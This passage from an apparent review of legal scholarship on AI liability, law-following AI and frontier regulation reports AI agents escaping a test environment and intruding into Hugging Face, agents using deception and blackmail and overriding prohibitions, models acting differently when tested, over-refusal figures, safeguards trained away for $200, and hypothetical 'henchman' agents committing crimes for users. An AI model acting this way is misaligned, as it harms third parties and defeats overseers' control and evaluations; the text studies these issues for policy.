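Punitive damages also depend on the limits of insurance, because N includes only harm too large to insure. In the article, Weil assumed that companies could insure against up to $1 trillion in harm, a hundred times the ceiling he later gave AXRP. He told AXRP that courts should start with a low figure and raise it when a company proves it can buy more coverage. If a company showed it could buy a $100 billion policy, courts would use ordinary damages for the risk of harm up to that amount and punitive damages for the risk above it.

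*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a different scheme, modelled on the liability rules for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for certain critical accidents, but only up to a cap, and they would have to carry insurance. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer. The cap and the exclusivity limit what insurers could lose, which lets them offer more cover at lower premiums. The proposed cap is well above what the company could otherwise afford to pay, so victims should still get more than they would from a bankrupt developer.

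Capped liability is probably easier to insure than Weil's scheme, but it gives developers no reason to care about harm above the cap, which is the harm that worries Weil most. He also doesn't consider nuclear liability a good precedent for deterrence. He thinks it was never really meant to change incentives, and that the United States relies on heavy regulation to keep reactors safe.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI losses seen so far, but says that catastrophic risks are different. Another difficulty, according to Ramakrishnan, is that people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Its developer therefore can't foresee all the ways it might cause injury, and unforeseeable risks are hard to insure.

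In a forthcoming *Fordham Law Review* article, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw lessons from cybersecurity about the limits of using liability and insurance to regulate AI safety. Ramakrishnan cites them as broadly sharing his view that legal tools that apply after harm has occurred can't be the main protection against highly dangerous AI.

### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan has been writing about AI and tort law since at least 2024, when he, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey wrote a primer on liability for large-scale AI damage for the research organisation RAND. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* refers readers to the primer on what developers would owe for catastrophic losses under existing law. In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should keep negligence as the basis of liability for AI and improve it gradually, though most scholars who have written about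 AI liability prefer a stricter standard.

His main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm their models do, while much of the benefit goes to other people. For example, a developer has to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer is liable whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it may make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if providing the information was unjustified.

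Weil answers that governments should subsidise the beneficial kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the decision about the medicine, because the developer would receive the money whether or not the model answered. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would help, and no legislature is likely to design one. This argument is strong against strict liability for everything a model does, but weaker against Weil's version, which covers only harms that arise from abnormally dangerous properties.

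Ramakrishnan has separate objections to that narrower rule. Courts usually apply it to people who use dangerous things and rarely to those who sell them. Under an influential restatement of American tort law, an activity in common use can't be abnormally dangerous, so the argument gets weaker as more companies build powerful models. He also doubts that anyone can say which capabilities qualify. Even if a model that can attack a power grid by itself does, it's unclear whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, does too. He thinks courts would end up asking how risky it was to release the model and whether the company had a good enough reason, which they already ask explicitly in negligence cases.

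He also argues that strict liability gives a company worse incentives when a disaster would bankrupt it. In one of his examples, a company with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. An advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1 percent.

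Under strict liability, the company can lose at most its $5 billion. The advanced programme would save it an expected $25 million but cost $40 million more than the basic one. The company therefore stays with the basic programme, even though the public would be better off with the advanced one, which would prevent an expected $1 billion in damage. Under negligence, extra care might also persuade a jury that the company was not at fault, in which case it would owe nothing. That could save it up to $50 million, which may be enough to pay for the advanced programme.

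Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme as well. But on his own figures, that programme costs $190 million more than the basic one and saves the company at most $50 million in expected liability, so the company would need some other reason to adopt it, such as its reputation. The example also leaves out Weil's punitive damages, which would make the company pay for the risk in smaller cases that it could afford. It is therefore a good argument against strict liability with only ordinary damages, but it has little bearing on Weil's full proposal.

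The two also disagree about which harms negligence law can cover. In a July 2026 manuscript, Weil repeated his claim that victims can't win when no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong, because releasing a system with a large remaining risk can itself be careless. Courts have said this about drugs too harmful for anyone to take. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's misbehaviour. The developers all said that they had taken reasonable precautions. He seems to have the better argument for suits over chatbots, though courts have yet to apply it to a catastrophe.

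For victims who would struggle to prove fault, he suggests a malfunction rule. If a model clearly misbehaves, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, that alone would get the case to a jury. The developer could still try to show that it had been careful. One of his tests for a malfunction, taken from work on law-following AI, is whether the model did something that would be a serious crime or civil wrong if a person did it.

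Even with these changes, Ramakrishnan doesn't think tort law can control the largest risks. A developer that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence for future plaintiffs, so the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason not to look. This is especially worrying for frontier AI because the public depends on developers to discover what might go wrong. And once a company has caused more harm than it can pay for, it has little left to lose and might take even larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

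He suggests several statutes that could help. One would impose extra damages on a developer that caused harm without hiring independent experts to look for that kind of danger. Like Weil's punitive damages, these would exceed the victim's loss, but a court could apply them without estimating the chance of extinction. He doubts these statutes would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before any harm occurs, and must give outsiders the power to check.

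Ramakrishnan has changed his position. In September 2024, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. He now says they are emerging. Weil still wants liability to be the main tool, with regulation supporting it. He has long asked that any new safety statute state explicitly that it doesn't replace tort claims, because judges sometimes read regulation as displacing them.

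### Bills, testimony and court citations

Weil had a full draft of his article in January 2024, but the *Oregon Law Review* is not due to publish it until 2027, under a new title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Ramakrishnan already argues with it at length, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites it for its account of existing law. An author in this field can evidently influence the debate years before an article is published.

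Influence on legislation is harder to establish. In 2024, Weil told AXRP that he was talking with state legislators about bills based on parts of his proposal, and that many of the legislators were afraid to oppose the technology companies. A Harvard College listing for a talk he gave in February 2026 also mentions his work with legislators, but doesn't name a bill. This shows that legislators are willing to talk to him, but showing that he changed what they proposed would require a sponsor's statement or a bill that used his rule.

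Legislatures have become interested in AI liability, but according to Ramakrishnan they have mostly focused on injuries like those in the first lawsuits, such as suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged. California has passed a law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. A bill in Congress would let people sue AI developers under products liability principles, and one in Michigan would allow punitive damages for minors harmed by companion chatbots. Ramakrishnan doesn't connect any of these measures to the scholarship on catastrophic risk. Their drafters could easily have thought of them independently, since punitive damages and products liability are familiar tools.

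The best-known bills have used negligence more than strict liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* observed in April 2025 that the most prominent AI bills in the United States relied on tort liability, particularly negligence, for enforcement. California's Senate Bill 53 mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but its findings also call on them to take "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, which is close to the standard Ramakrishnan defends.

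Courts have just begun to hear these cases. In 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle it along with four related cases. Settlements like these give appellate judges fewer chances to write opinions that might cite a scholar's work.

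## Writing on AI agents that obey the law

The threat of damages gives a company a reason to prevent harm but leaves it free to decide how. *Law-Following AI*, which Ramakrishnan wrote with Cullen O'Keefe, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter of LawAI, proposes regulating how companies build AI systems. The article, published in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025, argues that, at least where the stakes are high, the law should require AI agents to refuse to do illegal things, even when their users order them to. The four doubt that lawsuits will be enough, as Ramakrishnan does in his own article on tort law.

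### From forum posts to a law review

O'Keefe first wrote about the idea in posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, and collected them as a series in August 2022. In one post, he argued that a superintelligent system that did whatever its user intended would be lawless by default. It might intimidate judges for its user, fabricate evidence or hide money from creditors. In another, he argued that lawless agents would undermine the agreements that people rely on for stability.

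Legal scholars had considered similar ideas, but usually imagined programmers translating a few specific rules into computer code, such as traffic laws for a self-driving car. Many doubted that this could work for law in general, because legal rules are often open to interpretation. Language models weaken that objection, since they can read a statute in ordinary English. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want developers to give agents a general disposition to obey the law. The agents would look up the relevant laws as they worked, and consult human lawyers in hard cases.

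### What makes an obedient agent dangerous

The article defines an AI agent as a system that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer. No such system existed when the article was published, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the definition is too demanding for a statute. An agent that could do most of those tasks would raise nearly all the same problems. But a much broader definition would cover much existing software that hardly needs the rule.

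Even if AI agents are loyal, consistently acting for the benefit of the person instructing them, developers must still decide what an agent does when that person would gain from a crime. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent that commits the crime an "AI henchman". A henchman breaks the law when the benefit to its user is worth the risk of getting caught. Otherwise it obeys the law, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

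AI henchmen, agents willing to break the law for their users, could be better criminals than people. They wouldn't testify against their users in exchange for a plea bargain, and their users could erase their memories. They might hide a crime from the user, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect healthy demand for such agents, since many ordinary people wouldn't mind an agent that broke minor laws for them.

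They worry most about governments. In one hypothetical case set in 2032, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival. The agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have a legal duty to disobey that order, and at least some would refuse. Anyone trying to seize power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse. Replacing them with AI agents that follow illegal orders would remove that protection.

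An agent could also break the law against its user's wishes, because developers don't yet know how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Unlike in the henchman case, the fault lies in the agent's training and not with the user.

### Why liability may not be enough

O'Keefe and colleagues would keep liability, but they think it will often fail, most clearly when the agent works for a government. They illustrate this with a prisoner who will lose his sight unless he takes a medicine every day. A warden who wants to punish him forges a doctor's note, the pharmacist stops the medicine, and the damage is permanent. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages for the warden, even if it can't be sued directly.

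If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner gets nothing. The statute only makes a "person" liable, and the agent isn't one. The medical staff aren't liable because the agent deceived them, so the state has nobody's liability to cover. The example leaves out the officials who installed the agent. The prisoner could try suing them, but he would have to show that they were deliberately indifferent to his medical needs, and they may never have heard of him.

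The case is weaker for private companies. Detecting an agent's crimes and proving they caused the harm could be difficult, and a company may be unable to pay, but these problems affect many kinds of lawsuit. According to LawAI's proceedings of the August 2025 workshop on law-following AI, participants disagreed about how serious the problems are. Some thought courts could adapt the rules that make employers pay for their employees' wrongs. Others pointed to cybersecurity, where insurance doesn't seem to have led companies to protect themselves better. Few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human employees.

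O'Keefe and colleagues propose controlling behaviour through design. They borrow the idea from the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who compared software design to a speed bump, which slows drivers without a fine. The law already does something similar with corporations. States charter companies only for lawful purposes, directors breach their duties if they deliberately make a company break the law, and courts can dissolve a company for repeated crimes.

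They would require an agent to pass a test of law-following before anyone could deploy it in a sensitive government job. They are unsure how far to go with private companies, because a licensing regime could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty. A milder rule would make developers disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably the agents follow them. Courts could let people cancel contracts that an AI henchman had talked them into, and government agents could refuse to deal with any agent without proof that it follows the law.

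### Duties without personhood

A law that tells AI agents what to do must treat them as capable of having duties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose treating an agent as a "legal actor", meaning that the law attributes actions to it and imposes duties on it, whether or not it has any rights. Lawyers often assume instead that only a legal person, such as a human being or a corporation, can have duties, and that making AI systems legal persons would give them rights too.

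O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an AI agent that can reason about the law and adjust its behaviour could have legal duties without rights. The law already does the reverse with young children, who have rights but few duties because they can't yet reason well about what they owe other people. We don't blame a knife for a stabbing, they write, but if a knife could sense that someone was about to commit murder with it and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to. They acknowledge that the main historical example of duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model. They also note that people might later be strongly tempted to give agents rights.

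Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds more comfortable precedents in Europe. Spain has a category called entities without legal personhood, which includes investment funds and associations of flat owners. Each entity has its own tax number and assets, and a court can fine it. Authorised unit trusts, a kind of British investment fund, are similar, and a regulator must approve each one before it operates. Hernandez Delgado suggests treating an AI agent the same way, with a pool of money set aside to pay for the harm it does.

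This would solve a practical problem that the *Fordham* article mostly leaves open, which is that a duty has little effect if nobody can collect when the agent breaches it. The comparison is limited because an investment fund acts through human managers. The Spanish and British rules show that a legal system can fine something that isn't a person, but they don't help a court decide whether an AI agent meant to do what it did.

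Most crimes and many civil wrongs require a particular mental state, such as intent or knowledge. Critics object that an AI system has no mind and therefore can't commit them. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts can't see into human minds either and already infer intent from circumstances. For an AI agent, the evidence could include its instructions, the information it had, and the reasoning it wrote out before acting. Researchers may eventually find evidence in its internal workings too.

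The law could also ignore the agent's mental state. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent might be treated as committing a crime if it did the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. Similarly, a 2025 Rhode Island bill would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries if their model did something that would be a crime, an intentional tort or negligence if a sane adult had done it.

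### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a useful test of these ideas because it was a real incident that nobody designed to suit the argument.

A person who did this would probably have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a federal crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and take information from it or damage it. They might also have committed trespass to chattels, the civil wrong of intentionally interfering with other people's property, including their computers. Neither rule clearly applies to the agents, because the law doesn't yet treat them as having duties.

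OpenAI had its own duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care. But American tort law imposes no general duty to avoid accidentally causing purely financial loss. If Hugging Face's losses were mainly staff time and repair costs, it could lose a negligence case even if OpenAI had been careless. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting victims recover such losses when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

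In a prosecution today, only the mental states of people at OpenAI would matter. If they expected the agents to stay inside the test environment, none of them intended the intrusion, and carelessness isn't enough for a crime of intentional access. A civil case, however, could turn on the agents' mental states. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's actions only if those actions were a tort, so a court that treated the agents like employees would first have to decide whether the agents had committed one. For trespass, that would mean asking what the agents intended.

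A court trying to determine intent would naturally start with the agents' written reasoning. If an agent wrote that it had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems and then entered them, the court could reasonably find intent. If it wrote that those systems were part of the exercise, the entry would look more like a mistake about which systems it was allowed to enter. If it wrote nothing about permission, that would prove little, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached a decision.

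A law-following design would still have let the agents take a hacking test, because breaking into a computer with the owner's permission is legal. An agent would have to stop where the permission ended, so besides knowing the statute, it would need a reliable way to tell which machines belonged to the test. It should probably stop and ask when it isn't sure.

The case also shows a gap in the proposal. The strictest rule that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest is a condition on deployment, so it would have come too late for these agents, which caused harm during testing. Another duty they list, which would require anyone developing an agent to take reasonable care to make it law-following, would have applied in time.

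It's less clear that this duty would have prevented the intrusion. The agents broke out of the environment OpenAI had put them in, so they were not henchmen carrying out its orders. If the company already wanted to contain them but couldn't, a legal duty might have led it to spend more on containment or delay the test, but wouldn't have shown it how to train agents that obey the law.

### Which laws, and who decides what they mean

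A developer that could train such agents would still have to decide which laws they should obey. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, along with basic tort law. They don't insist on every law, and think an agent that had to obey every minor rule might be too burdensome to use. They also think an agent might sometimes be allowed to take an action that could turn out to be illegal, as lawyers' clients often do.

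The workshop participants discussed what happens when compliance becomes automatic. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. Legislators may also have written some rules assuming that officials would enforce them only occasionally. If millions of agents obeyed every such rule to the letter, the rules could have effects that nobody voted for. LawAI's proceedings draw on earlier scholarship about perfect enforcement to suggest that perfect obedience is probably the wrong goal for many laws. Someone would then have to decide how much disobedience to build into the agents.

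Choosing which country's law an agent should follow is harder still. O'Keefe and colleagues assume for their examples that everything happens in the United States. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests that an agent could follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, or where its developer or user is based. The location of the people it affects may matter too. An agent could check its user's location and search a database of local law, but this wouldn't settle what to do when two countries' laws conflict.

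Some laws are unjust, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent could obey the law and still behave immorally, and that the law sometimes requires people to do things they think are wrong. They defend law as the most legitimate set of values available in a republic. Elected representatives make it and courts can review it, whereas a small group of employees chooses the values that AI companies build into their products. Law also comes from sources people broadly agree on and has a procedure for settling disputes about its meaning, which ethics lacks.

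This is a good argument in a working democracy, but it gives little reason for agents to obey the law in a dictatorship, where the law might require an agent to report its user for criticising the government. O'Keefe and colleagues say that law need not be the only constraint on an agent and that agents may also reason about morality. But an agent that could disobey the law on moral grounds would bring back the dispute about whose morality it should use.

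Vague laws raise the question of who interprets them. If an agent relied on its own reading, it might reach conclusions that no court would accept and then act on them. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule. American federal courts do something similar when they have to predict how a state's highest court would decide a point of state law. The agent's prediction needs limits, since an agent that could bribe the judge might predict a favourable ruling. Prediction also doesn't help with rules that courts rarely get to apply, including many of the rules that bind the executive branch.

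Lawyers disagree about how to read a law even when its words are fairly clear. A textualist follows the ordinary meaning of the words, while a purposivist asks what the law was for. LawAI's proceedings leave open which approach an agent should take, but note that developers will have to choose one and that agents would then apply it on a very large scale.

The workshop made more progress on the word "reasonable", which appears throughout the law. Participants discussed a study of how jurors decide whether someone was careless. It found that jurors give more weight to whether other people usually take a precaution than to its cost and benefit. Most scholars think jurors should do the reverse. Language models showed the same tendency as jurors, which suggests that a model might judge reasonableness about as well as a jury. Some scholars think that is too low a standard, because machines should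 outperform people at many tasks.

New scholars can still work on most of these questions, because O'Keefe and colleagues published them as a research agenda and answered few of them. LawAI and a Cambridge research centre planned a second workshop for about 100 people, more than twice the attendance of the first, at Jesus College, Cambridge, in June 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026*, scholars could attend without presenting a paper and could ask for help with travel costs if their universities wouldn't cover them.

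### Whether obedience can be trained

O'Keefe and colleagues describe aligning AI to law as especially attractive and tractable. Hernandez Delgado, an independent researcher, finds the legal half of the proposal realistic but doubts the technical half. She accepts much of what they say about its legitimacy, but notes that laws can be out of date or favour dominant groups. Her main objection is that they don't show that aligning AI to law is technically easier than aligning it to values.

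She argues that an agent trained to follow the exact words of the law will look for ways to comply with them while defeating their purpose. Training it to follow the purpose avoids this, but an agent that can work out what a law is for already needs moral and social judgment. The developer would then face the same disputes about values that following the law was supposed to avoid.

She is right that many laws can't be applied without judgment, but some need much more of it than others. An agent can recognise that an order to kill a political rival is illegal without a theory of interpretation, and O'Keefe and colleagues care most about cases like this. Her objection is stronger when law-following is extended to consumer protection or privacy rules, where much of the disagreement is about what the rules are for.

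She also worries about what she calls "performative compliance". In some experiments, models have detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour to pass. An agent could obey the law throughout an evaluation, be approved for government work, and break the law once nobody was checking. A certificate would then make matters worse by leading officials to trust the agent more than they should. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods often fail, and they worry about deceptive agents when they discuss lawsuits. But they still rely on tests before deployment for the most dangerous uses.

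Hernandez Delgado would keep the proposal but add a benchmark that checks whether a model's respect for the law changes with the situation, training that makes lawful conduct part of how the model describes itself, and continued monitoring after deployment. Monitoring is probably the most reliable of these safeguards, because it doesn't depend on the training having worked.

### The wider programme of legal alignment

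Noam Kolt and Nicholas Caputo led the work on *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, published in January 2026. Its 17 authors include O'Keefe, the computer scientist Stephen Casper and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain. The paper divides research on legal alignment into three directions.

The first approach uses the content of law as a standard for AI behaviour, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose. It doesn't require new legislation, because a developer could train an agent to avoid fraud and respect copyright as a person must, whether or not those laws apply to the agent. Legislators could separately extend those laws to AI agents.

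The second borrows lawyers' methods of reasoning. Developers give their models written principles, which can be as vague as statutes. Judges have rules for interpreting unclear texts, and researchers have begun to test whether such rules help models apply their principles more consistently. Others are building collections of past decisions for models to reason from, much as courts reason from precedent. This work could be useful even to someone who doesn't think AI should obey the law, because it concerns how a model interprets any instruction.

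The third uses legal concepts to design AI systems that people can trust and that cooperate with one another. Participants in the 2025 workshop discussed one such concept, fiduciary duty, which requires people such as trustees and company directors to put someone else's interests first. They overwhelmingly agreed that AI chatbots meet the traditional conditions for imposing such duties. Some argued that an agent with duties to many people, perhaps including the general public, could do more good than one that merely obeyed the law. The agent with many duties would also have to decide whose interests to put first when they conflicted.

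Kolt, Caputo and their co-authors call legal alignment a lower bound that AI systems should exceed, and say it can't replace regulation of the companies that build AI. These limits make the programme easier to defend than a claim that law can solve the alignment problem.

### Tests and developers' rules

Most published tests measure whether models understand law. O'Keefe and colleagues report that on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time, but models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. GPT-5 later scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark. On law school exams, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, and OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. Legal knowledge is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, although a henchman would need it as much as a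 law-following agent would.

There is less evidence on whether models obey. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4.5 refused between 85 and 99 percent of the requests it was supposed to refuse, but complied with only 71 to 85 percent of legitimate ones. These tests measured compliance with OpenAI's content rules, which aren't the same as the law. Experiments by Anthropic in 2025 come closer to testing obedience to the law. Hernandez Delgado reports that capable agents resorted to deception and blackmail without being prompted to, and often overrode explicit prohibitions. Blackmail is a crime almost everywhere, so these agents clearly weren't law-following, at least in the situations the researchers constructed. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often newer ones would do the same.

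Developers have already published rules similar to the proposal. Anthropic's May 2023 constitution for its Claude models includes an instruction to prefer the response least associated with illegal, fraudulent or manipulative activity. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, requires them to comply with applicable laws and prohibits them from directly taking illegal actions.

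Both rules came before the *Fordham* article, so it can't be credited with them. O'Keefe and colleagues cite them as evidence that companies consider the idea workable. The scholars may have had more influence in Europe, where Winter advised the European AI Office on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A draft of the code listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies that developers of the riskiest models should consider, and defined it partly as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties of a person in the same position.

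The companies' rules are also much less demanding than the proposal. A company can rewrite its own rules whenever it likes, and O'Keefe and colleagues found it unclear how well the models followed them. OpenAI's rule also leaves the harder questions open, since a model told to comply with "applicable laws" still has to work out which country's laws apply.

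## Writing on regulation, constitutional limits and rights for AI systems

AI companies can rewrite the rules they set for their own models, and lawsuits mostly begin after harm has occurred. Scholars of public law, the law governing the state's powers, ask what legislatures and agencies should require of developers beforehand. They must also consider whether courts would uphold those requirements, because the US Constitution limits how governments may regulate speech, how much agencies can decide for themselves, and how far states can regulate on their own. Some scholars would also give AI systems legal rights, in the hope of making people safer.

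### Preparing for rare disasters

In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), Kolt asks how regulators could prepare for AI disasters that are "black swans". Nassim Taleb popularised this term for events with extreme effects that are hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crash. Kolt includes slow damage to democratic institutions as well as sudden events such as an attack on aviation systems, so his subject is somewhat wider than catastrophic AI risk.

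Kolt expects companies to spend too little on safety, partly because they are racing one another and partly because other people bear most of the harm. His example is an AI tool that helps programmers write code. If the code has security flaws, users of the finished software suffer most, although they never chose the tool. They may be unable to trace the flaw to the tool's developer, who can blame the programmer for not checking. Each user may also lose too little to justify a lawsuit, even if the total loss is enormous. Kolt's argument therefore applies to many ordinary harms, while Weil's argument about uncollectable damages covers only the largest.

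Kolt found that the American and European proposals of the time did little about general-purpose systems, criminals and terrorists who adapt AI, or damage to institutions. Under a draft of the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose system could escape the stricter duties by telling customers in the manual not to use it for high-risk purposes. The final Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, so Europe has narrowed the gap on general-purpose systems.

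His five principles for regulators include trying to anticipate large-scale harm, using several unrelated safeguards so that one failure doesn't cause others, and choosing methods that still work when AI systems become more numerous and complex. Regulators should also run experiments. For instance, they could pay people who find dangerous flaws in AI systems, randomly assign them different rewards, and plant some flaws to see whether anyone reports them.

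The fifth principle, that regulators should give more weight to the worst outcomes, is the most contentious. Kolt draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on maximin, a rule for choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI will either add $10 trillion to the economy or cause $50 trillion in damage if governments do nothing. With compulsory testing, it will either add $7 trillion or cause $5 trillion in damage. A government following maximin would require testing, however unlikely the disaster. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it would require testing only if the chance of disaster were above about 6 percent, assuming that testing reduced the damage but not the chance.

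Under maximin, regulators therefore don't have to estimate the probability of a disaster, as a jury would to set Weil's punitive damages. But they also have to ignore good evidence that a disaster is unlikely. Sunstein considers maximin a poor guide to most public policy and reserves it for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. People disagree about whether AI is such a case, since many in this field offer rough probabilities.

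*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, opposes writing new laws for specific technological threats. It argues that the law must not chase technology, however fast technology moves. One danger it cites is regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the agency that is supposed to regulate them. This is a serious worry for AI, because a handful of companies know far more about frontier models than any agency does. Kolt would probably respond by proposing several competing regulators, including private auditors, though companies that choose and pay their own auditors may prefer lenient ones.

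### Regulating the technology as well as its uses

Governments have usually regulated what people do with a technology, for example by setting speed limits for cars. An IBM representative urged Congress to treat AI the same way and regulate only its applications, such as screening job applicants. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) calls this approach myopic. It argues for "systemic" regulation, which would also cover how developers design, train and test a system.

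They give four reasons. First, some risks come from the technology itself and arise wherever people use it. Second, passing a separate law for every risk would be slow and leave gaps. Third, developers can't ensure that people will use a general-purpose system as intended. Fourth, new dangers may appear that no legislator foresaw.

An experiment by MIT researchers illustrates the third reason. They asked a Meta model, which had cost an estimated $5 million to train, how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus to release it. The model refused. The researchers then removed its safeguards with about $200 of further training, and it gave step-by-step advice. A law against releasing the virus would still apply to whoever used that advice, but by then it might be too late to prevent the harm.

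Arbel and colleagues propose a licensing system. A company would need approval before it developed a new AI system or used one in a new setting, and might have to show that the system was safe, accurate and fair. They want the regulator involved in training as well as release, because some mistakes happen during training. In one case, a programming error at OpenAI reversed the goal of a training run while the researchers slept, and produced a model that wrote the worst text it could. They would also restrict or prohibit especially risky work, such as AI that improves itself, and want regulators to be cautious about models that anyone can download.

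Licensing suits some of these risks better than others. A regulator could refuse to approve a model that helps people make weapons. Reviewing models one at a time seems less likely to prevent mass unemployment, which Arbel and colleagues also list, because no single model would cause it.

They too defend maximin, and consider the obvious objection that slowing AI down could also be catastrophic if people later needed it to stop a pandemic. They answer that governments could relax the rules in an emergency. In a footnote they add that even if it might then be too late to develop the technology, this can't justify having no regulation at all. That is fair, but it doesn't settle how strict the rules should be.

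### Legal definitions that stop working

Any law on frontier AI has to define which models it covers. LawAI's 2024 article on how to define "frontier model" addresses this task, and its article *The Governance Misspecification Problem* explains why it is difficult. Legislators often can't write their real purpose into a rule, so they use a proxy that is easier to measure, such as a speed limit for safe driving. Governance misspecification occurs when the proxy fails and the rule no longer achieves its purpose.

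The idea comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points rather than for winning. It learned to drive in circles, collecting bonuses and crashing into other boats, and never finished the race.

Legislators make similar mistakes. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which added royalties to the price of digital recording equipment. Congress expected people to use digital tape, and the Act's definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. The Act was obsolete within six years. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act didn't apply because the player copied its music from a computer.

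The closest precedent for AI is the US limit on exporting supercomputers, which the government defined by processing speed. In 1991 the threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government had to keep raising the threshold, which reached 85 billion in 2000. By then buyers could exceed any limit by linking cheap computers together, yet the government kept using the measure until 2006.

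Senate Bill 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations had already appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Suppose a legislature adopts this threshold because it wants to cover any model that could give expert help with a biological weapon. In the table, whose figures are all invented, training such a model takes 2 × 10^26 operations at first, better methods halve this number every year, and the price of computing halves every two years.

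| Years after the law passes | Operations needed for a dangerous model | Price of 10^26 operations | Cost of a dangerous model | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | $200 million | Yes |
| 2 | 5 × 10^25 | $50 million | $25 million | No |
| 4 | 1.25 × 10^25 | $25 million | About $3 million | No |

After four years, a small company could build the dangerous model without having to comply with the law. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that such a threshold will also become overinclusive, covering models it shouldn't. In this example, a company could exceed it for $25 million, perhaps with a video generator that poses no such danger. Overinclusion seems the smaller problem if the purpose is to prevent dangerous capabilities, because a general-purpose model above the threshold would probably be even more capable than the one legislators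 feared.

The article suggests avoiding proxies where possible, stating the law's purpose in its text so that judges can interpret it accordingly, and checking regularly that the rule still works. It also recommends that agencies update thresholds quickly, though this depends on how much power the agency has.

### What the Constitution allows

Congress can give an agency broad powers over AI, but an agency that relies on an old statute is vulnerable to legal challenge. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic and political significance. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A licensing system for frontier models would almost certainly need a new act of Congress.

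Biden's executive order on AI shows how limited the existing authority is. It required developers to report on their largest models under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute mainly concerned with military supplies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so courts never decided whether the statute allowed the reporting requirement.

Even under a clear statute, an agency may be slow to regulate, because it usually has to publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments, and wait 30 days after publishing the final version. It can skip some of these steps for good cause, but a company may sue if it does. Export controls have been a partial exception. After the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay within the limits, and a year later the department issued a rule against selling those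 too. Congress has given the department unusually wide powers over exports, and an agency regulating AI models domestically wouldn't have such powers unless Congress granted them.

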